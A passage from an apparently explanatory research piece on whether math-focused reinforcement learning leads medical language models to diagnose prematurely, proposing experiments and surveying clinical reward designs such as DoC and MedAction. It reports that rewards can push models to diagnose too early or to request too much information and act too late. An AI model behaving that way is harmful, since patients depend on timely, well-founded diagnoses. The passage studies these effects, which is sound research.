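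With 1,050 cases, chance variation in the cases alone would usually produce a difference of less than about 5 percentage points between two copies. Two runs of the same training can also differ, so each kind of training would need several runs. The researchers should record how accurate each copy is when it sees the whole case, because they might otherwise mistake a loss of medical knowledge for haste. They should also record how often each copy never answers, so that they don't mistake a general refusal to answer for patience.

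The size of the effect would matter as much as its direction. Suppose the starting model diagnosed too early in 35% of cases and the copy trained on complete problems did so in 45%. The training would then cause some early diagnoses, but most would have another cause.

A smaller experiment would need no training. It could use MedEVM to evaluate the published checkpoints that Kirichenko and colleagues tested for abstention, which are Tülu 3 before and after its RLVR stage. That stage also trained the model to follow instructions that a program can check, so the result would not reflect training on mathematics alone.

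The closest published work trains models directly on clinical tasks. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) uses simulated tasks in which a model requests information and then commits to a decision. The tasks are simple enough for the researchers to calculate the best stopping point exactly. They designed the tasks to show how different rewards change information gathering, and they warn that a reward strongly favoring it can make a model request too much information and act too late. Tasks like these would suit the experiment above because their best stopping point accounts for the downside of waiting, unlike the stopping point in MedEVM.

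Other teams have started to put the timing of a diagnosis into the reward. *DoC* (2026) penalizes any diagnosis given before a marked point in the conversation, even a correct one. After that point, a correct diagnosis earns less credit the longer the model delays. A wrong diagnosis is penalized more than never giving one. *MedAction* (2026) rewards the right diagnosis and also gives credit for each test, unless the model's leading diagnosis moves further from the truth after the model sees the result. Such a shift followed 4.6% of tests under this reward, compared with 15.2% when the model was rewarded for tests that matched a reference list.

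Training of this kind could hide or remove a habit learned from mathematics. The order of training therefore matters too, and developers would have to test a medical model again after its last training stage to know how the finished model behaves.
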